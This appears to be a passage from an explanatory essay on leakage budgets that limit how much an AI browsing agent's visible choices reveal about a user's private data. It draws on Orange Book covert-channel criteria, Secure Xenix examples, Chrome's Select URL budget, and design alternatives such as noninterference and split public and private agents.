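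Checking compliance is harder. Suppose the developer divides the bit among ten visits, so that the agent may leak 0.1 bits in each. To show with 95% confidence that the agent stays within this limit, a tester would need about 336 sessions, 42 with each condition, and the agent would have to take the general link in all of them. The result would apply only to one version of the model on one page, and the operator could change the page the next day. Testing the agent also cannot reveal who else receives the operator's logs.

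An inspector can be more confident if ordinary software enforces the limit, because the inspector then has to examine the software rather than the model. For example, if the software lets the agent make only one choice between two pages, and nothing else the operator sees depends on the file, the agent can leak at most 1 bit.

Whether a budget prevents harm depends largely on the length of the secret. With a budget of 20 bits, an observer has at most one chance in 2¹⁰⁸ of guessing a random 128-bit key, but the same budget does not protect a diagnosis. Even the 1-bit budget only limits how often the harm occurs, since the agent may still reveal the diagnosis in one visit out of seven. Yuan and colleagues similarly caution that ADLER's charge limits disclosure relative to a public reference but does not measure what an individual answer reveals.

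How useful the agent remains depends on the task. The shop's general link completes the purchase, so the agent loses little by taking it six times out of seven. An agent researching treatments has no equivalent link, and a single search that named the condition would leak 3 bits.

### The 1985 criteria

The US Department of Defense set limits on leakage in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, also known as the Orange Book, which it published in 1983 and adopted as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. The limits applied to computers that held data at several levels of classification and served users with different clearances. On such a computer, a malicious program with access to secret data could use a covert channel to signal that data to someone without clearance.

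One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gives three thresholds:

| Maximum rate of the channel | Guidance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | Too high for a system that claims to be secure | Many computer terminals ran at about this rate |
| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings | Some slow channels are deeply built into a system, and slowing them further could be very costly |
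| Over 0.1 bits per second | The system should be able to record the channel's use, where possible | Administrators can then detect significant leaks and respond without slowing the system |

These thresholds limit the rate of a leak but not its total. A channel that runs at 1 bit per second can carry 86,400 bits a day. At a tenth of that rate, it could still reveal in 30 seconds which of eight conditions a person has.

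Only the three highest grades, B2, B3 and A1, required an analysis of covert channels. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992), B2 required developers to look for storage channels, in which one program changes something that another can read. B3 added timing channels, and A1 required formal methods for the search.

Developers also had to measure or estimate the maximum rate of each channel they found. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, advises them to assume no noise and no other running programs, so that the estimate is an upper bound. He works through two example channels in the Secure Xenix operating system.

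One channel used a table of files that all programs shared. A program with access to secret data could fill the table or leave space in it, and another program could tell which by trying to open a file. This channel could carry 47.63 bits per second, enough to transmit a 64-bit key in 1.3 seconds. The other channel depended on whether a program could delete a directory, and carried 0.512 bits per second. Under the guideline, developers should close or slow the faster channel if they can, and make it possible to audit the slower one.

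The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report Honeywell Multics MR11.0* (1986) reports that Honeywell had closed some of the covert channels in its commercial operating system, Multics, slowed others, and set the system to log the use of still others. The estimates of channel speed assumed the fastest processors available. The center began its evaluation in December 1982 and gave Multics a B2 rating in June 1986. The rating applied to one release with specified fixes, on listed hardware, in its most secure configuration. A rating for an AI agent would need similar limits, but it would expire much sooner if the provider often updated the model.

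Logging covert channels also had limits. According to Gligor, auditors often cannot distinguish a program that is signalling from one that is using the same functions normally. Even when they detect a signal, they generally cannot tell what leaked, because the sender can encrypt the data. A log of an agent's clicks would have the same weaknesses.

### Why the thresholds were a poor guide to harm

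Gligor writes that the thresholds of 0.1 and 1 bit per second "are not justified based on any specific policy". He argues that an acceptable rate depends on what the system protects.

The first system holds 10,000 satellite images of about 2 million bits each. At 10,000 bits per second, a channel would take over three minutes to leak one image and would leak less than 0.2% of the collection in an hour. Gligor considers this threat negligible. The second system produces 64-bit encryption keys that remain in use for eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, a channel could leak a key in under 11 minutes, so he suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which a key would expire before it had fully leaked. The acceptable rates in the two examples differ by a factor of five million.

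Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, show that even a limit of zero on a channel's long-run rate can fail to protect a short secret. In their example, the first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. The average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer, so the channel's capacity is zero. But the channel can still send four bits without error in 15 units of time. Identifying one of eight conditions needs three bits, which take seven units.

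They propose adding a "small message criterion", which states how long a message the system may leak, how quickly and how accurately. A leakage budget can cover the same points by specifying the secret, the period and the accepted chance of a correct guess.

Proctor and Neumann object more broadly to tolerating slow leaks, because noise and delay only postpone the leak. They describe a channel that sends one bit about every 17 minutes, with a 25% chance that each bit is wrong. Someone who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question can have it sent repeatedly, accept the more frequent answer, and be 99% confident in it after about five hours.

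They accept slow channels in a few cases, such as when military data stops being secret before it can leak. They argue that security standards should not otherwise allow flaws that designers could avoid.

### Chrome's budget for choosing a page

Google's Chrome browser had a budget closer to what an agent would need, because it limited how much a choice among web pages could reveal. The budget applied to Select URL, a feature for companies, such as advertisers, whose content appears on many websites. A company could store data about a user as the user visited those sites. A small isolated program could then read the data and choose which of several pages to show, such as an advertisement the user had not yet seen.

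The company's code on the surrounding website could not detect which page the program had chosen. But if the user clicked through to another site, its operator could learn which page they had come from, and so something about the stored data. The *selectURL API Explainer* allows up to eight pages per choice and deducts log₂ n bits from the leakage budget for a choice among n pages. This is the counting bound, so a choice among eight pages uses 3 bits whatever the pages contain.

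Google's *Select URL overview* describes three limits:

| Limit | Period | When Chrome charges it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 bits for each company's site | The past 24 hours | When the user clicks through from the chosen page |
| 6 bits for each company's site | One page load | When the company requests a new choice |
| 12 bits for all companies together | One page load | When any company requests a new choice |

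Google added the limits per page load as a temporary measure because the early version allowed other leaks that did not require a click. The combined limit restricted what several companies on the same page could learn by pooling their information.

When the remaining budget was too small, Chrome showed the first page on the company's list and charged 1 bit if the user clicked through from it. Chrome also gave the company's code a placeholder immediately, so the time the program took to choose revealed nothing to the company.

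The budget was precise and easy to check because every choice passed through one browser function, where the number of pages on the list was available. Checking it did not require estimating the prior or judging whether the stored data was sensitive. A developer could apply the same rule to an agent that chooses from a fixed list of links.

But the budget only limited how fast a company could identify someone, and did not prevent tracking over longer periods. About 33 bits are enough to give each person in the world a different number. The explainer shows how a company could use eight pages to reveal three bits of a user's identifier per click, so 11 clicks would reveal 33 bits. The daily limit would spread those clicks over three days. The destination site would have to recognise the returning user, for example by a login, to combine the clicks.

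In October 2025, Google announced that it would retire Select URL and many other parts of Privacy Sandbox, its project to limit tracking across websites. Google cited low adoption, so the decision provides little evidence about whether the budget protected users.

### Objections and replies

A common objection to budgets is that bits do not measure harm. One bit might reveal that a user has a serious illness, and another which brand of printer they prefer. A developer can respond by giving sensitive facts their own budgets or by using g-leakage, which weights each guess by its value to the observer.

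Weighting requires someone to decide what the facts are worth. Proctor and Neumann accept this for data that has a price, but consider it foolish to put a price on data kept secret for national security. A diagnosis is also hard to price. A simpler option is to limit the share of affected users whom the agent may expose. This avoids setting a price, but the developer still has to know in advance which facts are sensitive.

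The developer also usually doesn't know the observer's prior. A bound on maximal leakage holds for every prior, but the developer still has to set a tighter budget if some observers can already guess the secret fairly well.

A budget can also miss channels that nobody thought to list. Evaluators had this problem in the 1980s, and Proctor and Neumann note that even formal methods tended to miss timing channels. The best remedy is to send everything through a single metered exit, as in L3M's design, and to meter timing and silence too. The developer then doesn't need to find every way the secret could influence the agent. But the meter cannot cover what users do themselves, such as buying a medicine that the agent recommended.

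Small leaks add up over repeated sessions and over many users. A running total for each secret limits how much leaks over repeated sessions, provided it never resets while the secret matters, but it does not limit how many people are exposed. If a million people each use the shop agent once, the agent could reveal about 10,000 diagnoses with certainty and stay within a budget of 0.1 bits per visit.

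A developer can set a separate limit for the whole population. To keep the expected number of exposed users at ten, the developer could let the agent follow the matching link in only one visit out of 100,000, which is a maximal leakage of about 0.0001 bits. Confirming this by testing would take about 300,000 sessions without a disclosure, so the developer would need software that enforces the limit.

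The most serious objection is that a budget tight enough to protect a short secret may prevent the agent from doing its task. ADLER's results support this for written answers, and Moskowitz and Kang show a similar conflict in a shared database. In their model, a user can update a record only if every user with a higher clearance accepts the change, so a user with a higher clearance could signal secret data by accepting or refusing.

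The system could obscure these signals by refusing updates at random. With 15 users and a 10% chance that each refuses, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15. But an honest user would then need about five attempts per update.

Other channels are much easier to close. Many operating systems used to number programs in the order they started, so a gap in the numbers revealed that another program had started something. The order had no purpose, so the numbers could be assigned at random instead. Gligor puts the rate of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second, and says that random assignment can reduce it to a negligible level with almost no loss of performance.

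The same applies to some of an agent's behaviour. If an agent has to visit 70 known websites and the order doesn't matter, it can always visit them alphabetically, which removes up to 332 bits of possible leakage with little downside. When the agent's usefulness depends on the visible choice, as in medical research, no budget avoids the conflict between usefulness and privacy. The user then has to accept the disclosure, give up some of the benefit or arrange the task differently.

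### Alternatives to a budget

Four other approaches can be better than a budget, depending on the secret and the task:

| Example | Approach that fits best |
|---|---|
| An agent books a flight for a user whose files contain a diagnosis and a password that the booking does not need | Allow no dependence on the secret |
| An agent checks a user's union membership, then registers them for an unrelated event | Clear the context between sites |
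| An agent writes to a user's clinic and then to their employer | Set rules about appropriate disclosure |
| An agent compares public information about treatments with a user's medical file | Separate private reading from public browsing |
| An agent books an appointment that has to fit a user's private calendar | Set a leakage budget |

A leakage budget of zero is equivalent to noninterference, which means the agent's behaviour can't depend on the secret at all. This is the best rule when the task doesn't need the secret, and the simplest way to comply is to never let the agent read it. An inspector can check the agent's access to files without estimating any probabilities. The rule protects a yes-or-no fact as well as it protects a long key. It is too strict for tasks in which a public action has to depend on private information, such as placing a pharmacy order.

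Clearing the context means starting the agent afresh on each site with only the information it needs there. This suits consecutive tasks that are unrelated. If the context is completely cleared, agents should behave as they did in Shahriar and colleagues' baseline sessions, where they usually chose the general option, although the study did not test this.

The software would also have to clear the agent's notes, saved files and long-term memory. If the second task needs a result from the first, passing on that result may pass on the secret too. For example, an agent that reads a medical file and then looks for a specialist needs to know what kind of specialist to find. Clearing the context also doesn't stop websites from recognising the user by an account or cookie.

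Rules about appropriate disclosure, such as those based on contextual integrity, work better than a leakage budget when the main question is who may know a fact. A budget in bits would treat a user's clinic and employer alike unless someone first decided what each was entitled to know.

Disclosure rules are harder to enforce than to state, and the audits in *AgentPrivArena* reduced leaks but did not eliminate them. A developer might therefore use these rules to set what the agent may reveal to each recipient, and a budget to limit what else that recipient can learn.

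Separating private reading from public browsing goes back to older designs for secure computers. Proctor and Neumann describe a system with separate hardware for each classification level and no electronic connection between levels. People can carry public data to the secret side by hand, but the machines cannot send anything back. The design has no covert channels, but it is inconvenient and often inefficient. Proctor and Neumann warn that complicated procedures for moving data could cause frequent accidental leaks. They recommend a more practical version, in which each processor handles only one level but shares specially designed disks and network equipment with the others.

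L3M's split between a public and a private agent applies the same idea to AI. The public agent might collect all the common treatments for a broad group of illnesses. The private agent would then choose the relevant parts and report only to the user. If the initial brief contained nothing private, the websites would learn nothing about the user's condition, and no budget would be needed.

Splitting the work between a public agent and a private agent works best when the public agent can gather everything relevant in advance. A user with a rare illness may need several rounds of research, each based on what the private agent found in the user's file. Every new request then reveals something about the file, so the developer needs a budget for the messages between the two agents.

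A budget is most useful when a task requires some disclosure but the secret contains much more than the task needs to reveal. Suppose a user's calendar records whether they are free in each of 40 half-hour periods, which could hold up to 40 bits. An agent that chooses one of eight appointment times reveals at most 3 bits, if nothing else about the booking depends on the calendar. A total budget of 12 bits would allow four bookings and keep most of the calendar private. The budget would not protect any particular half-hour, so a user who wanted to hide a weekly therapy session would need a separate rule for that period.
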